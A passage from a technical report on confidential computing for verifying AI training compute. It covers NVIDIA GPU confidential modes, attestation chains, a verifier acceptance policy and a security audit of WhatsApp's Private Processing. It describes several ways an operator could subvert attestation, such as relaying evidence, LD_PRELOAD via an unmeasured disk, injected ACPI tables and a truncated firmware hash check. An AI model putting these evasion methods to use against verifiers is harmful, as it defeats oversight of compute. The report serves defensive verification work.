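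Parts of this account are inference. NVIDIA's diagrams show the three processors, but the company has not published their specifications, and the startup order given here comes from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, the FSP sets up the confidential mode and produces the attestation report, but the company's patents assign both tasks to SEC2. Gu and colleagues follow the patents and suppose that NVIDIA moved these tasks as the design evolved. Their description is not quite consistent, since it gives SEC2 sole access to the GPU's identity key but ties the matching certificate to the GSP's boot code. They also conclude from the driver's source code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell GPUs.

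They argue that the division of labor doesn't affect security, because all these processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is true for a customer willing to trust NVIDIA's chip as a whole. But a government that wanted to review the attestation code before relying on it would first have to find out from NVIDIA which processor runs it.

### Protected GPU memory

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region. According to the NVIDIA slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a small part stays outside for encrypted command buffers and encrypted transfers between GPUs. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing any memory outside. Copy engines, which have their own AES encryption hardware, move bulk data across the boundary, encrypting it on the way out and decrypting and checking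 it on the way in.

Data inside the protected region is in plaintext. The H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the package to probe it. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, has external memory chips. NVIDIA (2025) states in its R580 driver release notes that the card encrypts traffic between its processor and those chips.

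The host normally reaches a GPU's control registers and memory through windows in its address space, called base address registers (BARs). In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host's access to the protected region and to most of the registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB register window in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, returned a value. NVIDIA has not documented what the registers behind those 1,042 reads do. The test didn't include writes, so it doesn't show whether an operator could use any of these registers to interfere with the GPU.

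Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the GPU disables its hardware debugging port and gives the server's baseboard management controller only basic health data. This matters when an operator is under inspection, because its staff normally have full access to the machine through that controller.

### Session keys and device identity

The driver and the GPU now need encryption keys that the hypervisor cannot learn, although the hypervisor can see every message between them. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for authenticating devices and opening encrypted sessions. The driver opens the session, the GSP answers, and they carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a number g and a large prime p. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, while the GPU picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises what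 it received to its own secret power, so both arrive at

(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ mod p

The hypervisor can read gᵃ and gᵇ but cannot feasibly compute gᵃᵇ from them. It could still pose as the GPU, running one exchange with the driver and another with the real GPU. To prevent this, the driver needs proof that the messages it receives come from a genuine GPU.

That proof starts with the device identity key, which NVIDIA fuses into each GPU. The identity key certifies the attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports. The GPU derives the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as an AMD chip derives its VCEK.

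Five certificates connect the report to NVIDIA's root key. The GPU supplies the two for its attestation and identity keys, and the driver supplies the other three, including the root. NVIDIA's checking software replaces that root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a matching chain. The software also queries an NVIDIA server to check whether any of the certificates has been revoked. The report has room for 64 measurements and identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the software uses to look up the reference values.

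On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six with SEC2. The other 32 are for the eight logical copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's kernel. All 44 keys disappear when the GPU resets.

The driver doesn't run any work until software in the guest sets a "ready" flag. NVIDIA's attestation tool sets the flag after a successful check, but according to the R580 notes, users can also set it by hand. The flag keeps a careful customer from using an unverified GPU by accident. An outside verifier can't treat it as evidence that anybody checked the GPU, because an operator that controls the guest could set it without running the check.

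### The path of one buffer

Suppose the CPU has just run the Adam update on 1 MB of weights and the training program needs to send them back to the GPU. In all the confidential modes that NVIDIA's R580 release supports, the weights go through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in memory that the guest shares with the host.

1. The program calls a normal copy function in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. The CUDA driver in the guest reads the weights from private memory, encrypts them with a host-to-device key, and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer.
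2. The driver submits a copy command, and a copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe by DMA.
3. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it, and writes the weights to the protected region.
4. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes on the plaintext.
5. For each block of gradients, a copy engine encrypts the data with a device-to-host key and writes it to a staging buffer. The driver decrypts it into private memory, where the CPU can start the next update.

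Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, observed the host's part of this process directly in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. While copying 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the host, they recorded 17,505 calls to a decryption function in OpenSSL, a standard cryptography library. Each call handled about 517 KB, the size of the staging buffer, so the 1 MB of weights would take about two rounds. They measured about 10 GB per second, not the full PCIe speed that Red Hat gives for encryption, because a single CPU core does the host's share for each GPU.

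The encryption uses AES-GCM, which produces a ciphertext C from a plaintext P and an authentication tag that the receiver can check. AES-GCM also needs a 96-bit initialization vector (IV), which must be different for every message under the same key. If two messages share an IV, an eavesdropper can combine them to get

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. This can reveal a lot about both messages. The driver and the GPU therefore each keep a counter, use it as the IV, and increase it after each message.

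The counters also prevent replay of PCIe traffic. If an attacker records message 7 and sends it again when the receiver expects message 12, the receiver checks the tag with its own counter, the tag doesn't match, and the transfer fails. Host memory lacks this freshness guarantee against a physical attacker, who can therefore still replay the optimizer's averages stored there between steps.

Each key has a limited supply of IVs, so long-running programs need new keys from time to time. NVIDIA's R580 release did not support automatic key replacement on Blackwell GPUs or in the eight-GPU Hopper mode. For the Hopper mode, NVIDIA tells users to shut down the CVM and relaunch it. A verifier following a long training run would then have to attest the new CVM and link its evidence to the old CVM's evidence.

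The staging buffer also affects which programs can run. CUDA normally lets a program register existing host memory so that the GPU can access it directly. This cannot work when the memory is private, and NVIDIA lists the registration functions as incompatible with confidential mode. Programs that use these functions for offloading would need changes.

### What the host can still see and change

Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU and looked in each for information that the host could still read or alter.

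| Traffic | What it carries | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management requests and the GPU's replies | Headers and queue positions, which the host can also change |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The driver's reads and writes of protected GPU memory | Timing that indicates the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each new report |
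| Unified virtual memory | Pages that move automatically between CPU and GPU | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders themselves, and completion signals that the host can change |
| CUDA | User data, GPU programs and their settings | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Tampering matters more to a verifier than leaks do, because the operator already has the model and the data. The driver encrypts the content of each command to the GSP and the GSP checks it, so the host can't forge a command. But the positions that mark which command to read next are in plaintext. Editing these positions might let the host make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder commands.

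The queue is easy to find. The driver keeps a table of 129 addresses in shared memory, and the first entry is the table's own address. An attacker only has to scan the memory for a page that begins with its own address.

Gu and colleagues conclude that this could partly undermine the integrity of execution, but they did not show that anyone could use it to change the result of a computation. They tested one H100 at a time with drivers from the 550 and 570 series and reported the findings to NVIDIA, so later drivers may behave differently.

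The gap in the last row is more serious for a verifier. The CUDA traffic includes the programs the GPU runs, their arguments and their launch settings, which together determine what it computes. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA driver request keys for the copy engines and SEC2. They infer that the copy engines decrypt the programs and that SEC2 decrypts and checks the smaller settings, but they call this "reasoned speculation". If they are right, an operator outside the CVM cannot replace the GPU's program in transit.

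### Connecting several GPUs

NVIDIA's first confidential mode attached one GPU to one CVM. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results and gradients over NVLink throughout each step. An attacker who tapped those links could read or change the data, even if every GPU had approved firmware.

For eight-GPU Hopper servers, NVIDIA introduced Protected PCIe mode. The mode assigns a single CVM all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still passes through encrypted staging buffers, but traffic between the GPUs is in plaintext because NVIDIA dropped NVLink encryption to improve performance. NVIDIA also extended attestation from the GPUs to the switches, so a verifier can detect a switch with the wrong firmware or configuration, but not a probe on the wires between a switch and a GPU.

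In the full multi-GPU mode for Blackwell, up to eight GPUs share a CVM, and traffic over NVLink is also encrypted. Gu and colleagues describe how such encryption can work in principle. Each pair of GPUs shares keys, and an eight-GPU server has 28 pairs. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to the small unprotected part of its memory. The receiving GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own protected region. Gu and colleagues could not test this scheme because their H100 server did not support confidential mode with several GPUs.

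| Mode | GPUs in one CVM | CPU-GPU traffic | GPU-GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU (Hopper and Blackwell) | 1 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | None |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | 8, with 4 NVSwitches | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Plaintext over NVLink |
| Multi-GPU confidential mode (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted over NVLink |

NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 are inconsistent about the Blackwell mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as supported, but the R580 release notes list a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per CVM. NVIDIA had lifted this limit by June 2026, when Asad and Grunseid published tests of eight B200 GPUs in a TDX virtual machine with encrypted NVLink, using driver 595.71.05. Confidential mode still blocks an NVSwitch's normal ability to copy data from one GPU to several others at once, so programs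 that use it need a slower alternative.

Training across servers raises a similar problem. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards bypass host memory, as incompatible with confidential mode in the R580 release. Gradients bound for another server would have to travel through the staging buffer to the CVM, which would encrypt them again for the network. This is slow, but it helps a verifier because attested software on the host would handle all the traffic between servers.

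### Trusted I/O

The staging buffer is a workaround for the rule that devices can't access private memory. With trusted I/O, a guest can admit a device that has attested, and the device can then access the guest's private memory by DMA. The CPU, the GPU, and any PCIe switch between them must support trusted I/O.

Joining a GPU to a CVM involves three protocols. SPDM authenticates the device, collects its measurements and sets up keys. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) uses hardware at the two ends of the PCIe link to encrypt and authenticate all traffic on it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device interface joins a CVM, operates inside it and leaves.

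When the hypervisor assigns a GPU to a CVM, the host contacts a trusted component in the GPU, the device security manager, over SPDM. A trusted component on the CPU side, the TEE security manager, checks the GPU's identity and measurements against its policy and passes the evidence to the guest, which makes the final decision. If the guest accepts the GPU, the two security managers set up the protected link.

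Intel's version of trusted I/O is TDX Connect. The TDX module, which already controls the CPU's address translations to private memory, also manages the device's translations, and the IOMMU enforces them. The T-bit in each encrypted PCIe packet identifies traffic from a trusted device. AMD's version, SEV-TIO, gives the IOMMU a Secure Device Table of each device's security attributes. The IOMMU uses this table to control access once the guest has accepted the device.

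Without the staging buffer, the GPU requests the 1 MB of weights from private memory, the CPU's memory controller decrypts it, the link hardware encrypts it for PCIe, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect performance to improve because the driver no longer has to copy and encrypt the data in software. Security should improve too, because the hardware encrypts all the traffic on the link and programmers don't have to decide which structures to protect. Most of the exposed data that Gu and colleagues found was in shared memory, and a driver written for trusted I/O could move it to private memory.

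Trusted I/O requires the guest to trust the GPU more. With a staging buffer, a GPU with a firmware flaw can damage only the results it returns and the data in shared pages. With trusted I/O, it could read or overwrite the guest's private memory, including the software that the CPU measured at launch. In TDX Connect, the GPU formally becomes part of the CVM's trusted computing base. IDE covers only the PCIe link, so it doesn't prevent replay in host memory.

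CPU and GPU makers have announced or specified the hardware for trusted I/O, but software support lags behind. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe trusted I/O in one passage as an alternative for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs and drivers, and in another as a future option. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's release notes for the later 590 driver list only staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. They add that Linux first gained support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow in later versions.

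Asad and Grunseid's tests in June 2026 still used driver-managed staging buffers. NVIDIA's notes for a later driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, mention a fix for "bounce-buffer CC modes". This wording suggests that NVIDIA distinguishes these modes from another kind, but it doesn't establish that trusted I/O works. A verifier planning around the systems documented here should therefore assume a staging buffer between the CPU and the GPU.

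## How CPU and GPU evidence is combined and checked

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) and its GPUs produce separate reports. Intel or AMD certifies the key that signs the CPU's report, NVIDIA certifies the key that signs each GPU's, and neither report identifies the other chip by default. An operator could therefore present reports from two servers as if they came from one. Suppose server A runs approved software but has no GPU, while server B has a genuine GPU and unapproved software on its host. A's CPU report and B's GPU report would both be valid, but the verifier would know nothing about the host that controls the GPU.

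Composite attestation combines CPU and GPU evidence into a single verdict. Before relying on that verdict, the verifier must confirm that the reports describe the same machine at the same time.

### Binding the reports together

If the CPU and the GPU both sign the same nonce, neither report can be older than the request that supplied it. But a shared nonce doesn't show that the two chips work together, because the operator could forward it to a CPU in one server and a GPU in another.

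The encrypted session links the guest to the GPU, because only the GPU that the driver authenticated can read what the guest sends. But the verifier takes no part in the session, so it has to rely on the guest's software to report accurately which GPU is at the other end.

The verifier can identify that software from the CPU's measurements. If they match an approved driver and an approved program for collecting evidence, the verifier knows that the program will request a report only from the GPU in the session. The program can then tie the GPU evidence to the CPU evidence by computing

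R = SHA-512(n ‖ k ‖ g)

where n is the nonce, k is the public key of the guest's connection to the verifier, and g is the set of GPU reports. R is 64 bytes long, exactly the space that TDX and SEV-SNP reports leave for the guest's own data. If somebody replaced a GPU report afterward, the hash would no longer match the one in the signed CPU report. An unapproved program could compute R from server B's GPU report just as easily, so the hash is useful only if the verifier recognizes the program.

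The GPU's report doesn't cover the part of the driver that runs on the CPU. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security firm CENSUS, points out that a malicious driver could load genuine firmware and still tamper with the session's setup. The CPU evidence therefore has to cover the driver, for example through a dm-verity hash of the disk that contains it.

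### Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services

Intel and NVIDIA each run an online service that checks evidence on a verifier's behalf. Intel's is called Trust Authority and NVIDIA's is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Intel (2026) describes how the two services handle a composite request:

1. A client program in the guest passes a nonce to the GPU driver and collects a signed report and certificate chain for each GPU.
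2. The program obtains a TDX quote and sends all the evidence to Trust Authority. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.
3. Trust Authority checks the TDX quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS.
4. NRAS compares the GPU measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a signed token.
5. Trust Authority checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's token, embeds the token in its own, and returns the result.

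The final token is a JSON Web Token, a signed list of named statements called claims. It has one group of claims for the trust domain and another for the GPUs. Intel's sample token expires five minutes after it is issued.

If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Trust Authority returns no token, and the nonce may expire before the client can try again. An operator could therefore blame a missing token on NVIDIA. Intel also offers a local component that checks the GPU evidence without calling NRAS each time, but this component still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

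A composite token alone is not evidence that the CPU and GPU share a server. Intel's description of the architecture allows the GPU to be "local or remote", and its sample token has no claim about whether the GPUs are bound to the trust domain. The verifier has to get that assurance from the measured guest software.

A verifier should also ask for the original evidence. CENSUS found a bug in Intel Trust Authority during its tests and warns that a client must compare the token with the quote it submitted. Without that comparison, the client is trusting the service rather than the hardware. A verifier can also check a TDX quote itself, without Trust Authority, using certificates and version data that Intel publishes.

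### The draft IETF profile

Different services return different tokens, so a verifier that uses several needs separate rules for each. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (2026), Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common format for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The IETF's page for the May revision lists the proposal as an individual draft, not the work of an IETF group. They published another revision on July 19, 2026.

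The format divides the claims into three parts:

- **The CPU.** These claims give the TDX measurements, the version of the TDX module, settings such as debug mode, and an identifier for the physical platform.
- **The guest.** These claims come largely from a TPM, which is virtual in the sample token. They cover whether secure boot was on, whether anyone could debug the kernel, and whether the operating system would load unsigned programs.
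- **Each GPU.** These claims give the GPU's model, the status of its certificates, and the result of comparing its measurements with the reference values. Another claim gives the report's purpose, because a GPU can also produce reports for routine monitoring, and nobody should be able to pass one of those off as evidence of confidential mode.

The format keeps the hardware's reported values separate from the attestation service's conclusions, so a verifier that disagrees with a conclusion can work from the reported values. An overall status and an optional claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, appear above the three parts. The claim records whether all the parts are "provably bound to each other", with a value of "true", "false" or "unknown". Intel's sample token lacks this assurance, but the profile's definition of the claim doesn't include a test for it, so a verifier would need to know how the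 service reached its answer.

Kostal and colleagues assume that the hardware stays fixed after setup and that any change, such as adding a GPU, requires a new attestation. They also assume that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. Training on eight GPUs violates the second assumption at every step. The profile is meant to help a customer decide whether to release a secret, not to model how data moves within a workload.

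The draft's sample token has an overall status of "affirming", the favorable result. Its CPU claims, however, mark the platform's security version as "OutOfDate" and cite two Intel security advisories, and its GPU claims list firmware for which the service found no reference value. The sample is only illustrative, and it identifies the same GPU as a Hopper chip in one field and a Blackwell chip in another. But a service could return a favorable status for a server that a stricter verifier would reject, so the verifier needs its own policy.

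### An acceptance policy for an eight-GPU server

An operator declares that a TDX server with eight B200 GPUs will fine-tune a model, with the optimizer offloaded to the host. The verifier recorded the identifiers of the CPU platform and the GPUs during an earlier visit, and it has reference values for an approved guest image. That image contains the GPU driver, the training program and the program that computes R. The verifier's policy could look like this, using the names in Intel's token:

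| Claim | Expected value | Reason for rejection if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Token signature and `exp` | Intel's signature, not yet expired | The token may be forged or out of date |
| `tdx_report_data` | R, the hash of the nonce, guest key and GPU reports | The quote may be old, or somebody may have swapped a GPU report |
| `platform_instance_id` | The identifier recorded for this server | A different server produced the quote |
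| `attester_tcb_status` | `UpToDate` | The platform may have known security flaws |
| `tdx_mrseam` | Hash of an approved TDX module | An unknown module could misreport the guest |
| `tdx_mrtd` | Hash of the approved virtual firmware | Unknown firmware could falsify later measurements |
| `tdx_rtmr0` to `tdx_rtmr3` | Values calculated from the approved image | The kernel, driver or training program may be different |
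| `tdx_td_attributes_debug` | `false` | The hypervisor can access the guest's private memory |
| `tdx_td_attributes_migratable` | `false` | The operator could move the guest to another server after the check |
| `ueid` | Eight different values, matching the recorded GPUs | The operator left out or substituted a GPU |
| `eat_nonce` | The verifier's nonce, for every GPU | The GPU report may be old |
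| GPU certificate status | `valid`, and not revoked | The GPU may not be genuine, or NVIDIA may have withdrawn its certificate |
| `measres` | `success`, for every GPU | The firmware doesn't match NVIDIA's reference values |
| GPU driver and VBIOS versions | Versions on the verifier's approved list | NVIDIA's reference values may include an older version with known flaws |
| `secboot` and `dbgstat` | `true` and `disabled`, for every GPU | The GPU may run unapproved firmware or allow debugging |

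The `ueid` row adds a check missing from Intel's sample policies, which check every GPU in the token but don't count them. Under those policies, a token that covered only seven of eight GPUs could pass while the eighth did undeclared work. Intel also advises against using `eat_nonce` in its policy language, so the verifier itself would compare the nonce after receiving the token.

One failed GPU is enough to reject the server. In another of Intel's samples, the first GPU passes, but the overall result is false because the second GPU's driver and VBIOS versions don't match the reference values. A cloud customer could take the second GPU offline and keep using the first, but the verifier in this example would need an explanation and then a new attestation.

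Requiring `UpToDate` is strict enough that the platforms in Intel's sample and the IETF draft's sample would both fail. An agreement might therefore give operators a fixed period to install security updates before the verifier rejects their servers.

### A test on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried to attest a CPU and GPU together on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel Sapphire Rapids CPUs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and published its results in April 2025. Intel's composite service did not work on these machines at the time because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the two attestations itself:

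1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the CVM. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, then obtains a TDX quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
2. The client checks Intel's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
4. The server program confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode, is not in developer mode, and is ready. It then attests the GPU through NRAS and returns NVIDIA's token over the connection.
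5. The client checks the token against its policy and uploads the workload over the same connection.

The certificate connects the GPU's token to the CVM. But the server program chooses the nonce for the GPU's report, so the client has to trust that program to request a new report.

CENSUS concluded that attestation generally worked as intended, and it reproduced several of the values a verifier would need. It rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source code and got the same hash as Intel's signed version. It also calculated the exact value of RTMR[1], the register for the kernel, from a public Ubuntu image. It did not calculate RTMR[0] in advance, because firmware and kernel events make that register harder to predict.

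Clients had to take other parts of the chain on trust. A Google tool could reproduce MRTD, the measurement of the virtual firmware, so a client could confirm that the firmware was Google's. The client could not review what the firmware did, because Google did not publish its source code. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module and compare the hash, so CENSUS treated that measurement as a black box.

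CENSUS's client also apparently lacked evidence about the GPU driver, although it had evidence about the kernel and the GPU firmware that the driver connected. The setup script installed the drivers when the machine first started, and RTMR[2], the register meant for software that loads after the kernel, remained at zero in the tests. CENSUS recommends checking the driver through the CPU evidence but does not report doing so. An operator could provide the missing evidence by building the driver into a measured disk image.

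### Which machine is answering

CENSUS's certificate check is a form of attested TLS. In TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections, a server normally proves its identity with a certificate from a recognized authority. Attested TLS supplements or replaces that certificate with evidence about the server's hardware and software.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that attested TLS protocols don't verify the server's identity. The client learns that it has reached approved software in a genuine TEE, but an attacker could have redirected the connection to any other server running the same software. If that server's TEE is compromised, the client has no protection.

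Sardar (2025) presented a formal analysis of an Intel protocol and an IETF draft to an IETF group. In both, the evidence stayed intact and the keys stayed secret, but neither protocol authenticated the server or bound the evidence to a particular connection. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) then analyzed seven ways of binding evidence to a connection and reported that all the industry implementations they examined were vulnerable. They trace the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, to binding evidence to a server whose identity the client has not yet checked.

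The problem is worse for a governance verifier than for most cloud customers, because the operator controls the network and owns all the servers. If the verifier checked only the software, one compliant server could supply the evidence for a hundred declared ones. Requiring a different platform identifier and different GPUs for each server would prevent this, provided the hardware keys are safe. An undeclared machine could still relay a declared machine's evidence, so the verifier must also authenticate the machine at the other end of the connection.

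Some researchers propose adding a second signature from a party that knows where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* combines the manufacturer's evidence with evidence from a TPM that belongs to the data center's owner. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organization confirms that the attested machine is its own. Both proposals assume the owner is trustworthy. *Proof of Cloud* justifies this assumption on the grounds that cheating would damage a cloud provider's reputation. When the owner is the operator under inspection, somebody else has to vouch for the machine. An inspector could visit the site and certify a key for each server, but would then need to know that nobody had moved the key.

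The IETF set up the *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group to write a standard for attested TLS. Its charter requires the protocol to keep ordinary server authentication and to bind the evidence to the connection. The charter also commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the standard. By October 2026, the IETF listed only one document that the group had adopted, a description of goals and use cases. Several drafts of the protocol itself were competing for adoption.

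The main disagreement is over when to send the evidence. Some drafts place this step during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) places it afterward. In the slides on the vulnerability, Sardar and colleagues argue that a long connection needs attestation after the handshake anyway, unless the two sides reconnect for every check. Sardar has an interest in this as a coauthor of the draft that sends evidence after the handshake, but the argument is a good one for training runs that last for weeks.

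*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, a system that attests individual connections without changes to the application or its TLS library. The tests used a confidential VM on Hygon hardware, not Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP.

### Attesting a rack as one system

In an eight-GPU server, one guest can have a session with every GPU, so a single CPU report can link all the evidence. This doesn't work for a rack such as NVIDIA's NVL72, which spreads its 72 GPUs over 18 trays. If each tray runs its own guest, each guest can provide evidence only for the GPUs attached to it. The verifier then has to establish that all the guests belong to the same rack and are working on the same job.

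The switches also matter more because their configuration determines which GPUs can exchange data. A verifier that checked every GPU but not the switches might miss a connection to a GPU outside the declared group. Encrypting traffic separately between each pair of GPUs would require keys for 2,556 pairs in a full rack, compared with 28 in an eight-GPU server.

The composite formats for single servers don't fit this rack design. Intel's service accepts eight GPUs per request, so 72 GPUs would need nine requests and a way to link the resulting tokens. The service also checks CPU evidence from Intel TDX, which the NVIDIA CPUs in these racks don't produce. The draft IETF profile also assumes TDX, and it rules out the sharing of confidential data over NVLink that makes the rack useful for training. Because NVIDIA makes the CPUs, GPUs and switches, their evidence could be more uniform, but the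 verifier would depend on one company for all of it.

In a June talk about the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's approach to confidential computing across several servers and described the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. They listed problems the industry still has to solve, including inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and how to bind separate components together so that nobody can relay evidence or substitute a part.

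Under the IETF draft's all-or-nothing rule, replacing one GPU during a repair would invalidate the verdict on all 72. A long training run would therefore need a procedure for attesting the new GPU, updating the list of approved components, and linking the new verdict to the old one.

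## What an attested host proves about its computation

When a verifier accepts the evidence from a server's CPU and GPUs, it learns what software the server started with. It usually also needs to determine what the server then did and whether that was allowed. Determining this takes four separate claims, and the report from a confidential virtual machine (CVM) supports only the first by itself.

| Claim | What a CVM report contributes | What else the verifier needs |
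|---|---|---|
| This code was loaded | Signed hashes of the measured software | Assurance that nothing unmeasured can change how the software behaves |
| This code is still running unchanged | Evidence that the hypervisor cannot alter the guest's memory | An image that nobody can enter or modify, or new measurements of the running program |
| This code did a given computation | A signed field in which the program can put a hash of its inputs and outputs | A measured program that records them correctly |
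| That computation obeyed a rule | Nothing | A review of the code and data against the rule, and a program that enforces the rule or records enough to check it |

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, a white paper on a service that handles users' messages inside CVMs, lists code integrity as a property of a TEE and defines it as preventing unauthorized parties from adding, removing or altering the code running there. This guarantee is weaker in governance because the operator may have built the image and authorized itself to change it.

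### Why training software is hard to measure

A hash is most informative for a program that does one fixed job, but training software is much more flexible. Most of it runs in Python, so the processor executes an interpreter, which runs whatever script it receives. A verifier that recognizes the interpreter's hash therefore learns almost nothing about the computation unless it also has hashes of the scripts.

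Just-in-time compilers generate machine code while a program runs, often to make GPU programs faster for a particular model. The measured disk image doesn't contain this code, so the verifier has no reference value for it. Configuration can also change what a program does without changing any program file. For example, a single flag could select another dataset or turn off logging.

Some data files can contain code. Developers often store model weights in Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary instructions when a program loads the file. An operator could declare such a file as a model and use it to deliver a program.

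### Gaps in WhatsApp's measurements

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review WhatsApp's Private Processing service before launch. The service runs AI features such as message summaries in SEV-SNP virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, and it is designed to prevent Meta's own staff from reading the messages. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, considered attacks by Meta insiders with physical access to the servers, which makes the audit unusually relevant to governance. The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Several of the 28 would have let the host change what a CVM did while its attestation report stayed valid.

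One vulnerability came from a disk of configuration files that the host supplied at startup. No measurement covered the disk, but the confidential virtual machine (CVM) used one of its files to set environment variables for a service that ran with full privileges. An attacker could have set `LD_PRELOAD`, a Linux variable that makes a program load an extra library, and pointed it at malicious code on the same disk. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in these variables and checks for dangerous variables.

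Another involved the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs. Hess and colleagues created a table for a nonexistent device and had the hypervisor supply it at startup. The guest ran the table's program, which wrote a value they chose to an address in the guest's memory. The launch digest didn't change, because the tables are not part of the guest's initial memory. Meta fixed this with a bootloader that verifies signatures on the tables.

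Even measured files could mislead a verifier. For each directory of model weights and prompts, Meta published a hash of the files' contents, taken in alphabetical order of their names, but the hash didn't cover the names. An insider could therefore include a harmless-looking extra file, wait for reviewers to ignore it, and rename the files so that the CVM loaded the extra one as its model. The audit's summary lists this issue as resolved, but its detailed entry marks it as unresolved and includes Meta's argument that it had already stopped these files from running unmeasured code.

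In other cases the CVM didn't act on a failed check or lacked the check entirely. When Hess and colleagues altered one of the private files, the verification program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. The CVMs also switched on the GPUs' confidential mode without verifying their attestation, so another device could have posed as a GPU.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues before launch and partly resolved four. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to implementation, not to the TEE model, and expects other deployments to repeat them. This is encouraging for a company that wants its system to be secure, but an operator under inspection could leave the same kind of gap on purpose, and a verifier that found it would have trouble showing that it was deliberate.

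### Closing the gaps

The simplest remedy is to put less in the image. Gloria Z describes an image with only a kernel, the program that starts other programs, and the application. It has no package manager, command shell or remote login, so there are fewer ways to change its behavior after startup. A GPU server still needs a kernel because the GPU driver depends on one.

The measurement should then include everything that affects the computation. Read-only disks with dm-verity cover program files, scripts and fixed settings. For settings that vary between runs, Gloria Z gives the example of Tinfoil, which sells private AI services and commits to a configuration file in the measured kernel command line. A small boot program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report.

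On TDX, the guest can also extend a runtime register with the hash of each program, script or setting before using it. The measured software that does the hashing must also block anything it hasn't hashed from loading. Developers could avoid just-in-time compilation by compiling the GPU programs in advance and storing them on the verified disk. If that sacrifices too much speed or flexibility, the measured software could hash the generated code before running it, but somebody would then have to work out which hashes are acceptable.

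A reference value is useful only if somebody knows which source code produced it. Hess and colleagues illustrate this with Meta's virtual firmware, which an employee compiled by hand. A dishonest employee could have modified the firmware to compare only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash when checking the kernel and initial RAM disk. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so the employee could have used trial and error to find a malicious RAM disk that matched. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the change.

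Reproducible builds let anyone compile the published source and get an identical image. They are still uncommon, because compilers and build scripts often add details that differ between machines. Meta responded to the audit with automated builds that record which source went into each image, but outsiders still cannot reproduce the whole image. A governance auditor could get similar assurance by running the build itself.

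### Changes after startup

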